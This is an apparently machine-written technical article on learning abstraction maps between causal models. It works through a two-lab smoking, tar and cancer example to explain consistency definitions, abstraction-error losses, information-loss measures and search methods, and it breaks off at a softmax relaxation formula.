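# Learning abstraction maps between causal models from data

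## Two causal models of one system and the map between them

A causal model describes mathematically how the quantities in a system influence one another, so that one can work out what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. Several causal models can usually describe the same system. A physicist can describe a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule, or by its temperature, pressure and volume. A political scientist can model an election voter by voter or district by district. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Abstraction learning, a newer branch of the subject, uses data to estimate the map from the detailed model to the coarse one.

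Much of the formal theory goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which defined what it takes for two causal models to be consistent descriptions of one system. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) later set up the learning problem with an example of two research labs that both study lung cancer. One lab records whether a patient smokes, has tar deposits in the lungs, and develops cancer. The other records only smoking and cancer. Each lab has a causal model of its own variables, and the problem is how to translate between them. With some invented probabilities added, this example is small enough to work through by hand.

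### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM), in Judea Pearl's formalism, has endogenous and exogenous variables. The endogenous variables are the ones the modeller cares about, here smoking S, tar T and cancer C, each equal to 0 (no) or 1 (yes). The exogenous variables, also called noise, represent everything the model leaves out. Each endogenous variable is a function of its direct causes and its noise, and all the randomness comes from a probability distribution over the noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the first lab's graph is S → T → C. Most work on learning abstractions assumes that causal graphs have no cycles.

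Let the noise variables U_T and U_C be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first lab's functions are then:

T = 1 if U_T < 0.2 + 0.6 S, and otherwise 0

C = 1 if U_C < 0.1 + 0.5 T, and otherwise 0

The probability of tar is 0.2 without smoking and 0.8 with it, and the probability of cancer is 0.1 without tar and 0.6 with it. Smoking depends only on its own noise, and the share of smokers can be anything.

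An intervention, written do(T = 1), replaces the function for T with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. In the graph, the arrow into T disappears. This differs from observing that T = 1. Suppose half the population smokes, and 80% of people with tar in their lungs are smokers. Observing tar is then evidence of smoking. But if an experimenter put tar into everyone's lungs, the share of smokers would stay at one half.

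The effect of smoking on cancer follows by averaging over tar:

P(C = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

P(C = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5

Once its parameters are fixed, an ordinary statistical model defines a single joint distribution, whereas an SCM defines one for each intervention. A coarse model must reproduce that family of distributions to be useful for causal reasoning.

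The modeller chooses which interventions belong to the family. Rubenstein and colleagues make the list of permitted interventions part of the model, and illustrate it with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. Somebody who cannot reach the switch and has no curtains can still remove either bulb or both, so the list contains "first bulb off", "second bulb off", "both off" and the null intervention of leaving everything alone, but nothing that turns a bulb on. Whether a given map is consistent often depends on what the list contains.

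### The abstraction map and the intervention map

The second lab's model has two variables, S′ and C′, and a single arrow between them. Its function for cancer, with uniform noise U, is:

C′ = 1 if U < 0.2 + 0.3 S′, and otherwise 0

The first lab's model is the low-level model, and the second lab's is the high-level one. The abstraction map τ takes a complete low-level state to a high-level state. Here it drops tar, so τ(s, t, c) = (s, c). The intervention map ω takes each permitted low-level intervention to a high-level one. Here it takes do(S = 1) to do(S′ = 1), do(C = 0) to do(C′ = 0), and doing nothing to doing nothing.

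Applying τ to samples from a low-level distribution produces samples from a distribution over high-level states, the pushforward. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(P_L under do(i)) = P_H under do(ω(i))

where P_L and P_H are the low-level and high-level distributions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the equation as two routes that must end in the same place. On one route the experimenter intervenes in the detailed model and translates the outcome upwards with τ. On the other, the experimenter translates the intervention upwards with ω and reads off what the coarse model predicts. This is interventional consistency.

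The smoking example passes the test. Under do(S = 1), the low-level model assigns probability 0.18 to neither tar nor cancer, 0.02 to cancer alone, 0.32 to tar alone and 0.48 to both. Summing over tar gives cancer a probability of 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.5, which matches the high-level function for S′ = 1. For do(S = 0), both models give 0.2. The remaining interventions (none, setting cancer, and setting both smoking and cancer) also match, provided both labs assume the same share of smokers.

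Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping variables on which nobody intervenes gives an exact transformation in any acyclic model. The noise of the remaining variables absorbs the randomness of the dropped ones, so U in the second model combines the effects of U_T and U_C in the first. This can make the remaining noise variables dependent. If tar also caused shortness of breath, a model without tar would need dependent noise for cancer and shortness of breath, so the theorem does not assume independent noise.

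Suppose the first lab now adds do(T = 1) to its list. Under this intervention, cancer has probability 0.6 and smoking keeps its natural distribution. No high-level intervention produces this result. Setting S′ gives cancer a probability of 0.2 or 0.5, setting C′ makes it certain or impossible, and doing nothing gives a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The previously exact map is therefore inconsistent for every choice of ω, even though neither model has changed.

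Other failures come from τ itself. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials that raised it through diet gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradictions to a bad abstraction. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect in the coarse model.

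Adding up or averaging variables is safe when the ones being merged do the same work. In a linear model where n causes W feed m effects Z through a matrix of coefficients, replacing each group by its average is exact if every column of the matrix has the same sum a, which means that each cause has the same total effect. The permitted interventions in that theorem set a whole group at a time. The average of Z then responds to the average of W with coefficient an/m. (That is the figure in Beckers and Halpern's restatement. The original theorem prints a/m, which seems to be a slip, since the sum of n causes is n times their average.)

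### How tightly τ should bind ω

The definition of exact transformation puts two conditions on ω. It must be surjective, so that every intervention listed in the high-level model corresponds to at least one in the low-level model. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, the same must hold for the high-level interventions they map to. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without the second condition, the distributions can match perfectly even when ω maps not intervening in the low-level model to setting a variable to zero in the high-level model.

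Beckers and Halpern think that these conditions are still far too permissive, and their counterexamples are persuasive. If two unrelated models each allow only the null intervention and put all the probability on a single noise setting, each produces only one state. Mapping every state of either model to the one state the other produces then makes each model an exact transformation of the other.

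A less artificial case has two binary variables. In the first model, X₂ copies X₁, and the only interventions set X₁. In the second, the variables are unrelated, and the only interventions set both to the same value. With τ as the identity and an ω that sends do(X₁ = x) to do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x), the two models are again exact transformations of each other, though only the first contains a causal arrow. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give a similar case where a causal link vanishes from the coarse model but the definition is still satisfied. They point out that fewer interventions leave fewer distributions to match, which weakens the tie between the models.

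Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ instead of letting it be chosen freely. To find the high-level counterpart of an intervention do(X = x), they apply τ to every low-level state in which X = x. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some group of variables Y has the value y, then ω maps do(X = x) to do(Y = y). If no such Y and y exist, the intervention has no high-level counterpart. They also require τ to be surjective, so every high-level state corresponds to at least one low-level state. Finally, they require a map between the noise settings of the two models under which the outcomes agree for each setting, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues require only that the probabilities agree.

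The smoking example also meets this stricter requirement. The noise in the first lab's model divides people into those who get cancer whether or not they smoke (probability 0.2), those who get it only if they smoke (0.3), and those who never get it (0.5). The noise in the second lab's model gives the same classes with the same probabilities.

Some interventions have to be excluded because the derived ω is undefined for them. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total. Fixing voter 3's vote at "for" restricts the group's total to between 1 and 33. This neither fixes the total at a single value nor leaves it free, so ω is undefined for this intervention.

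In another example, the low-level variables are the velocity, height and mass of an object, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Every pair of energies is still possible when only the mass is set, so the derived ω maps that intervention to the null intervention, even though changing the mass changes the energies. Beckers and Halpern repair the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities at once. The same problem occurs with tar. Every combination of smoking and cancer is still possible when T = 1, so the derived ω maps do(T = 1) to the null intervention, and the two models then give different probabilities.

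### Rischel's triple, and one notation for both styles

The second formal style comes from a 2020 master's thesis by Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel at the University of Copenhagen, and many of the learning papers use it. It assumes finitely many variables with finitely many values, and it breaks the abstraction into three pieces, which Zennaro and colleagues set out as follows:

- a set R of relevant low-level variables, the ones that are not simply dropped;
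- a surjective variable map φ from R to the high-level variables, which says what goes into what;
- for each high-level variable, a surjective value map α, which turns the joint values of the low-level variables behind it into a value of that variable.

For the two labs, R = {S, C}, the variable map sends S to S′ and C to C′, and both value maps are the identity. Because everything is finite, the value maps and the interventional distributions are all matrices, and consistency becomes an equation between matrix products. Write μ for the matrix of P(C | do(S)) in the detailed model, with a column for each value of S and a row for each value of C, and ν for its counterpart in the coarse model. Write α_S and α_C for the two value maps. The requirement is

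α_C μ = ν α_S

In the example, μ has columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), ν is the same matrix, and the value maps are identity matrices, so the equation holds. The left side is "intervene, then abstract", and the right side is "abstract, then intervene". A full check repeats the comparison for every pair of disjoint sets of high-level variables, or for only the pairs of interest. Real maps rarely satisfy the equation exactly for all of these pairs, so researchers measure the abstraction error, which is the size of the mismatch.

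The triple is easy to convert to the first style. The map τ applies each value map to its own low-level variables and ignores the variables outside R. The triple also gives the intervention map. An intervention that sets all the low-level variables that map to S′ is sent to the intervention that sets S′ to the value α_S assigns.

The other direction works only if, under τ, each high-level variable depends on its own separate group of low-level variables. Such an abstraction is called constructive. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, note that the component maps of a constructive abstraction determine τ completely. The energy example has no triple, because mass enters both kinetic and potential energy and a variable map can send it to only one of them.

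*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) proves that the triple and the constructive abstraction are equivalent if every combination of endogenous values can arise from some setting of the noise. Constructive abstraction is still stricter in one respect, because it also requires a map between the two models' noise variables. Rischel's definition cannot include such a map, since his models have no explicit noise variables.

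The definitions also differ in which low-level interventions they cover. Beckers and Halpern require a constructive abstraction to be consistent under every low-level intervention to which the derived ω gives an image. Read literally, this excludes the two-labs example, because ω maps do(T = 1) to doing nothing, which counts as an image. Schooltink and Zennaro's restatement lets the modeller choose the low-level interventions, and on that reading the example is constructive. The looser reading suits learning, where the interventions that matter are those somebody has data on or intends to carry out.

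One notation covers both styles. τ is the whole map from low-level to high-level states, ω is the intervention map, φ is the variable map, and α with a subscript is the value map for one high-level variable. Primes mark high-level variables.

It is useful to keep φ and α separate because they specify different parts of the abstraction. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review of the competing definitions, distinguishes a structural layer of variables and arrows from a distributional layer of values and probabilities. Fixing the structural layer still leaves many choices in the distributional layer. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, Y is the product of X, which is 1 or 2, and Z, which is always odd. The variable map matches X, Y and Z one to one with the high-level variables X′, Y′ and Z′. If the value map for Y keeps the number as it is, Y′ depends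 on both X′ and Z′. If it keeps only whether Y is odd or even, Y′ no longer depends on Z′ and the arrow between them disappears, but the abstraction is still consistent.

### From checking a map to learning one

In the theory so far, someone supplies the map τ and then checks mathematically whether it is consistent. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. They note that one can fix any two of the low-level model, the map and the high-level model, and ask what the third must be like. In abstraction learning, the map is the unknown.

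In the version of the problem that Zennaro and colleagues posed, both SCMs are known, and so are R and φ. The labs have exchanged models and agreed on which variables correspond, but they do not know how one lab's values translate into the other's. The task is to find the value maps that minimize the abstraction error, ideally to zero. *Structural Causal Models, Abstraction, and Learning* (Zennaro, 2024) describes this as filling in matrices whose entries are all question marks.

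One can do this by hand for the smoking example. Suppose the second lab stores its records as 0s and 1s and has lost the key, so nobody knows whether 1 means "yes". Each of the two value maps either keeps the coding or swaps it, which gives four candidates. The table gives the probability that C′ = 1 along each route, first for do(S = 0) and then for do(S = 1).

| Smoking codes | Cancer codes | Intervene, then abstract | Abstract, then intervene |
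|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| swap | keep | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| keep | swap | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| swap | swap | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2 |

Only the first candidate is consistent, so the interventional distributions alone recover the lost key. The third candidate shows why one intervention would not have been enough, because its two routes agree at 0.5 under do(S = 1) and differ only under do(S = 0). With more variables and values, there are soon too many candidates to list. Other methods start from less information, for instance from samples without the models that generated them.

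This problem is easily confused with causal discovery and causal representation learning. Causal discovery infers from data which of a given set of variables cause which, and its output is the graph of a single model. Causal representation learning starts with unstructured data, such as the pixels of an image, and tries to find variables that could serve in a causal model. Zennaro and colleagues regard causal representation learning as a possible preliminary or complement to their own problem, in which the variables at both levels are given and the map between them must be learned.

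## Abstraction error as a training loss

Interventional consistency either holds or fails, but a learning algorithm needs a number that shrinks as the map improves. Abstraction error is that number. For a candidate map τ, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a list of low-level interventions, each with its high-level counterpart ω(i).
2. For each intervention i, push the low-level distribution through τ.
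3. Measure the discrepancy D between the result and the high-level distribution under ω(i).
4. Combine the discrepancies into one number, usually the largest or a weighted average.

In symbols, the error for one intervention is

e_i(τ) = D( τ(P_L under do(i)), P_H under do(ω(i)) )

and the overall error is one of

worst case: e(τ) = max over i of e_i(τ)

average: e(τ) = Σ q_i e_i(τ), with weights q_i that add up to 1

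*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) gives one formula of this kind that covers most earlier losses, with an extra step for combining errors over different noise distributions. Training searches for the τ with the smallest error. The modeller's choices at each step affect which map training selects.

### Which interventions to compare

With Rischel's triple, the modeller lists pairs (X′, Y′) of high-level variables and compares the two routes to P(Y′ | do(X′)). Every pair contains an intervention, so the list excludes the null intervention. If two labs' models agree on how smoking causes cancer but assume different shares of smokers, the error between them is therefore zero. Under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, the different shares would count as a failure if the null intervention is permitted.

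Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that this insensitivity is only partial. Setting cancer has no effect on smoking, so the pair (C′, S′) compares only the shares of smokers. They suggest dropping such backward pairs, or keeping only the pairs that join a variable to its direct causes. The second option leaves at most one pair per variable, whereas the full list grows exponentially with the number of high-level variables. But the shorter list can miss errors, because a map can have zero error on X′ → Y′ and on Y′ → Z′ and still fail on X′ → Z′. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, also define an observational error, which conditions on X′ instead of intervening on it.

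It also matters whether ω changes with the map. In the triple, the value map for smoking translates do(S = 0), so swapping the codes changes which high-level intervention the learner compares against. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, instead assume that ω is known. If ω sends do(S = 0) to do(S′ = 0), somebody already knows which smoking code means "no". A loss that compares whole states then gives a swapped smoking map the maximum penalty, while a loss that compares only cancer gives it no penalty.

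### What each discrepancy needs

The simplest discrepancy is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For a yes-or-no variable, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence of p from q is infinite whenever p gives some probability to a state that q rules out, and it changes if p and q are swapped. Interventions make infinite values common because they fix variables at single values. A slightly wrong map can put all the probability on a state that the high-level model rules out, and an infinite loss gives the learner no direction in which to improve.

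The Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) )

The midpoint of two distributions covers every state that either one covers, so with natural logarithms the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) never exceeds √(log 2), about 0.83. Rischel chose JSD for a different reason, based on how errors add up when a model is abstracted in stages. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the error of the combined map should be at most the sum of the errors of the stages. JSD meets this requirement because it obeys the triangle inequality and, as the appendices to *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* explain, cannot grow when the same deterministic function is applied to both distributions.

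Neither KL nor JSD depends on how close states are to each other. If the high-level model puts a room at exactly 20 degrees, a map that gives 21 and a map that gives 40 both have a JSD of 0.83. Two finite samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a value, so the JSD between the raw samples is at its maximum even for a perfect map. The modeller therefore has to bin continuous data or fit densities first.

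The Wasserstein distance works on samples directly. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W(p, q) = min over transport plans P of Σ P(x, y) d(x, y)

For the room, it gives 1 degree and 20 degrees. If d is 1 for every pair of different states, W equals total variation. For one-dimensional Gaussians, the version with squared distances is (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where m and σ are the means and standard deviations.

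Someone has to choose the state distance d. When a state combines temperature in degrees with income in dollars, the units alone can determine which variable has the most influence on learning. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, leave d to the application and note that researchers can give a weight of zero to variables they don't care about. They also show that errors built from state distances can grow from one stage to the next. If an approximate low-level model is off by at most a, an exact abstraction of it can be off by ka, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches the distance between the two models' outcomes.

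Two discrepancies can rank the same maps differently. Felekis and colleagues used both JSD and Wasserstein distance to score several variants of their algorithm on a model of smoking, tar and cancer. One variant had a JSD of 0.013 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.171. Another had 0.087 and 0.025, so it was clearly worse on JSD but better on Wasserstein distance.

### Worst case or average

We can compare the ways of combining errors on the two-labs example because it is small. The table gives the total variation between the two routes to cancer for each of the four ways to keep or swap the labs' codes.

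| Map | do(S = 0) | do(S = 1) | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swap smoking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| swap cancer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| swap both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The identity minimizes both losses. Swapping cancer gives the largest loss under the maximum, while all three mistakes give the same loss under the average. This difference matters when no candidate is exact, or when the search stops before reaching the best one.

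The average also depends on the weights. If do(S = 1) gets 80% of the weight, the average error for swapping cancer falls to 0.12 and the others stay at 0.3. With equal weights and JSD instead of total variation, swapping cancer has the lowest average of the three mistakes, at 0.220 against 0.225 for the other two, though its maximum (0.44) is still the highest. Leaving out the square root in JSD reverses the order again, with an average of 0.096 for swapping cancer and 0.051 for the other two. Because the ranking of imperfect maps can change with the weights and the distance, results for a single loss give little information about it.

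Felekis and colleagues average the errors with equal weights, which the modeller can change. Zennaro and colleagues, who posed the two-labs learning problem, minimise the maximum error. They also let each error be weighted, for instance in proportion to how much data its intervention has. In one simulation they put 80% of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer. The error for that effect fell from 0.28 to 0.25, a drop smaller than the spread between runs.

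The worst-case error suits someone who needs a guarantee for every intervention on the list. Beckers and colleagues define their basic error that way, but they explain that it can be the wrong choice because an abstraction is often meant to ignore rare low-level cases. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, even if the average temperature is 70°F. They therefore introduce an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention implements a given high-level one. They average the error over the ways of implementing each high-level intervention, then take the maximum over the high-level interventions. This seems the most sensible of these schemes if the probabilities are known.

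Sampling noise is another reason not to use the plain maximum. With 100 patients per intervention, an estimated probability near 0.5 is typically off by about 0.05. Even the true map therefore has a positive measured error, and the maximum over a long list of interventions picks out the estimate with the largest sampling error.

### What a low error can hide

The loss compares distributions rather than individuals, so a bad map can still have a low loss if the learner is allowed to use random maps. Many algorithms use such maps. Felekis and colleagues, for example, learn one that sends each low-level state to a probability distribution over high-level states.

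In the two-lab example, both value maps could ignore their input. The smoking map could output the result of a fair coin toss, and the cancer map could output "yes" with probability 0.35. Under either intervention, the low-level route would then give cancer a probability of 0.35. The high-level route would average 0.2 and 0.5, which is also 0.35. The error would be zero, even though the translated records would contain no information about the patients.

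Comparing whole states rules out this pair of maps, because smoking and cancer are dependent in the coarse model but independent under the coin tosses. The comparison still fails to detect a map that copies S and then draws C′ at random, with a probability of cancer of 0.2 for non-smokers and 0.5 for smokers. That map reproduces the high-level distribution under do(S = 0), do(S = 1) and no intervention, although it does not use whether each patient has cancer.

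Deterministic maps can also hide disagreement about individuals. Suppose the second lab's model had different noise, so that a fifth of people get cancer only if they do not smoke, half get it only if they smoke, and the rest never get it. The probability of cancer is still 0.2 without smoking and 0.5 with it, so every loss described so far is zero with the identity map. In the first lab's model, however, smoking never protects anyone. The error that Beckers and colleagues define matches the noise settings of the two models and compares outcomes setting by setting, so here it is at least 0.2 even under the best matching. But computing it requires knowing how the noise works in both models, which cannot be learned from samples alone.

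In experiments, too, a lower loss can come with a less accurate map. Zennaro and colleagues compared learned value maps with the best ones, which they found by trying every possibility. In one scenario, removing a penalty that keeps the maps surjective lowered the average JSD loss from 0.72 to 0.68 but raised the average distance from the best maps, measured as the sum of absolute differences between matrix entries, from 3.0 to 5.0.

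### Measuring what the abstraction throws away

A consistent abstraction can still discard most of the information in the detailed model. At the extreme, a high-level model with one variable and one state is always consistent, a problem that becomes acute when the learner also chooses the high-level model. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, therefore propose minimising

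e(α) + λ i(α)

where i(α) is the information loss and λ sets how much it counts. To compute i(α), one starts from the high-level distribution and spreads the probability of each high-level state evenly over the low-level states that map to it. The loss is the JSD between this reconstruction and the true low-level distribution, without interventions.

In their example, the detailed model includes environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and the coarse model omits stress. The abstraction error is 0 and the information loss is about 0.44. For the two labs, with half the population smoking, the same calculation gives an error of 0 and a loss of about 0.29. All of this loss comes from tar, whose value the reconstruction assigns at random with equal probability.

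Their 2023 paper replaces the single observational measure with four interventional ones. The consistency equation uses the matrices μ for the detailed model, ν for the coarse one, and α_S and α_C for the value maps. The paper adds the pseudo-inverse α⁺, which maps from the coarse model back to the detailed one by spreading probability evenly.

A variation on the two-lab example distinguishes all four. Suppose the first lab grades smoking as none, light or heavy, and cancer as none, early or late. The probabilities of no, early and late cancer are (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) for non-smokers, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for light smokers and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) for heavy smokers. The second lab still records only yes or no for each, with a cancer probability of 0.2 for non-smokers and 0.5 for smokers. The last column gives the largest total variation.

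| Measure | Compares | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | α_C μ with ν α_S | 0.10 |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | μ with α_C⁺ ν α_S | 0.15 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | ν with α_C μ α_S⁺ | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | α_C⁺ ν with μ α_S⁺ | 0.05 |

IC, the abstraction error used so far, is 0.1 because the coarse model gives both light and heavy smokers a cancer probability of 0.5, while the detailed model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. IIL measures the error from replacing part of the detailed model with the coarse one. It is larger than IC because the coarse model also omits the stage of the cancer, so a heavy smoker's 0.4 chance of late cancer becomes 0.25 when mapped back to the detailed model.

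ISIL and ISC start from interventions on the coarse model. Both map do(S′ = 1) to an equal mixture of light and heavy smoking. This mixture has a cancer probability of exactly 0.5, so ISIL is zero. ISC compares detailed outcomes, and its remaining error comes from the stages of cancer among non-smokers.

That zero depends entirely on the half-and-half mixture, and Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas concede that an even spread may be physically meaningless. Rischel and Weichwald's version avoids this problem by adding an explicit map from high-level interventions to low-level ones. IC, by contrast, cannot reach zero for any coarse model that merges light and heavy smoking, because the two have different effects. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) note that most existing definitions fail in this situation, and they introduce projected abstractions,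 a generalisation that allows such merging.

IIL is always at least as large as IC and ISC, which are both always at least as large as ISIL. But the map with the lowest IIL need not have the lowest IC. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas tested this with a simulated lung cancer model of twelve variables and a coarse model of smoking and general health. They learned one abstraction by minimising IC and another by minimising IIL.

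The IC abstraction was much better at making the two models agree about health. Without smoking, the detailed model gave a probability of 0.607 and the coarse one 0.600, compared with 0.413 and 0.498 under the IIL abstraction. The coarse model then replaced part of the detailed one to predict car accidents. The true probabilities were 0.679 without smoking and 0.766 with it. The IIL abstraction gave 0.427 and 0.680, and the IC abstraction gave 0.256 and 0.341. The IIL abstraction was much more accurate here because it was learned by minimising the measure that fits this task, though its prediction without smoking was still poor.

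The results also depended on which interventions were included in training. In a second test, they minimised ISIL to predict lung cancer under three environmental conditions, where the coarse model's own probabilities were 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. Training on every causal pair gave 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. Training only on direct causes gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807, which were closer but still off by 0.12 to 0.18. When the loss is the maximum error across interventions, an irrelevant intervention that is hard to match can determine the whole solution.

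### Testing on held-out interventions

Learned abstractions need to be tested on interventions held out of training. The usual machine learning test, which measures error on new samples from the same interventions, is too easy. If the training data come only from do(S = 1), the identity and the map that swaps the cancer codes fit equally well. No number of new patients from that experiment would distinguish the two maps, but patients from do(S = 0) would.

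People want an abstraction largely to predict interventions they have not carried out, and only held-out interventions test that ability. Felekis and colleagues test this by removing one intervention and its high-level counterpart, learning the map from the rest, measuring the error on the removed pair, and repeating. The 2025 paper by Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras instead uses ordinary cross-validation, which holds out samples but keeps every intervention in training. Its scores measure how well a map handles new and corrupted data, but not how well it predicts new interventions.

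The held-out intervention should act on a different variable from the training interventions, not just set the same variable to a new value. The map that copies S and draws C′ at random passes every test that intervenes on smoking. Under do(C = 1), cancer is certain in the coarse model, but this map gives it a probability of 0.35 if half the population smokes, an error of 0.65. The held-out intervention also needs a counterpart in the coarse model. Every map between the two labs, including the correct one, would fail a test on do(T = 1), which has no counterpart.

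## Learning all the value maps together when both models are known

Zennaro and colleagues posed the two-labs problem and gave the first algorithm for solving it. The algorithm takes R, φ and the two discrete models as given, and learns only the value maps. Zennaro and colleagues call this the completion problem in their 2022 taxonomy of learning problems, where only checking a finished map is easier. The harder problems leave φ open as well, then the coarse model's probabilities, then the number of values its variables take, and finally the variables themselves.

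### Why the maps have to fit together

The two-labs example had a single consistency equation, so its two value maps had only one condition to satisfy. With three high-level variables there are several equations, and they share maps. One of the test scenarios shows how. The detailed model has four levels of smoking, three levels of tar, and cancer as yes or no. The coarse model has three levels of smoking and only two of tar. The detailed model's probabilities are:

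| Smoking level | Tar level 0, 1, 2 | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.45 |

Cancer has probability 0.3 at tar levels 0 and 1, and 0.6 at level 2. In the coarse model, the probability of tar is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 depending on the smoking level, and the probability of cancer is 0.3 without tar and 0.6 with it. The right maps merge smoking levels 2 and 3, merge tar levels 0 and 1, and leave cancer as it is, which gives an error of zero.

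An algorithm has to find these maps from three equations, one for each pair of variables:

α_T μ_ST = ν_ST α_S (smoking to tar)

α_C μ_TC = ν_TC α_T (tar to cancer)

α_C μ_SC = ν_SC α_S (smoking to cancer)

Each map appears in two of the three equations, so changing α_T to reduce the error in the first also changes the error in the second.

In this scenario each equation has only one exact solution, so a perfect search would recover the same maps from each equation separately. But the equations differ in how strongly they penalise a nearly correct map. If the learner swaps smoking levels 0 and 1, the smoking-to-cancer equation compares 0.33 with 0.36, a JSD of about 0.02, while the smoking-to-tar equation compares 0.1 with 0.2, a JSD of 0.10. A learner that uses only the smoking-to-cancer equation therefore incurs little penalty for the swap.

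The modeller also has to decide which equations to include. Three high-level variables give 12 ordered pairs of disjoint, non-empty sets, and Zennaro and colleagues chose theirs by hand. Some of the 12 are redundant. Once an intervention sets tar, for instance, setting smoking as well has no further effect on cancer, so the equation from smoking and tar to cancer repeats the one from tar to cancer. Zennaro and colleagues leave the automatic choice of a minimal list to future work.

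### Counting the candidates

A value map assigns one of N coarse values to each of M detailed values, and every coarse value must receive at least one. The number of such surjective maps is

N! S(M, N) = Σ (−1)^(N−i) · C(N, i) · i^M, summed over i from 0 to N

where S(M, N) is a Stirling number of the second kind, the number of ways to split M things into N non-empty groups, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from N. For the smoking map above, M = 4 and N = 3. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign the four levels. Subtracting 3 × 2⁴ = 48 removes the maps that miss a given coarse value, and adding 3 restores those that the subtraction removed twice, which leaves 36.

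The total number of candidates is the product over all the value maps. The formula reproduces the counts for all four of the paper's synthetic scenarios, which are variations on lung cancer:

| Scenario | What the coarse model changes | Candidates | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | drops tar | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Collapsing | merges environment with smoking | 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 | 0.13 |
| Extended | uses fewer levels | 36 × 6 × 2 = 432 | 0 |
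| V-structure | drops genes, merges coughing with fatigue | 2 × 2 × 14 = 56 | 0.21 |

The lowest errors are worst-case JSDs, which Zennaro and colleagues found by trying every candidate. In the collapsing scenario, the error of 0.13 arises because non-smokers have a 5% chance of tar in the detailed model and none in the coarse model. No relabelling of values can remove this difference.

When the numbers are this small, the obvious method is to try every candidate. The learning procedure in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* does this, and the computation it needs is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of pairs. But the number of candidates grows quickly. In the battery-coating study that accompanies the synthetic tests, one map takes 6 values to 3 and the other takes 25 values to 5, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ candidates.

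### From a discrete search to gradient descent

A value map is a matrix of 0s and 1s with a single 1 in each column. Gradient descent cannot move through such matrices, because there is nothing between 0 and 1 to step through. Zennaro and colleagues therefore relax the problem. Each value map gets a matrix W of unrestricted real numbers, with a row for each coarse value and a column for each detailed value. A softmax then turns every column into probabilities:

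A_ij = exp(W_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(W_kj / T)

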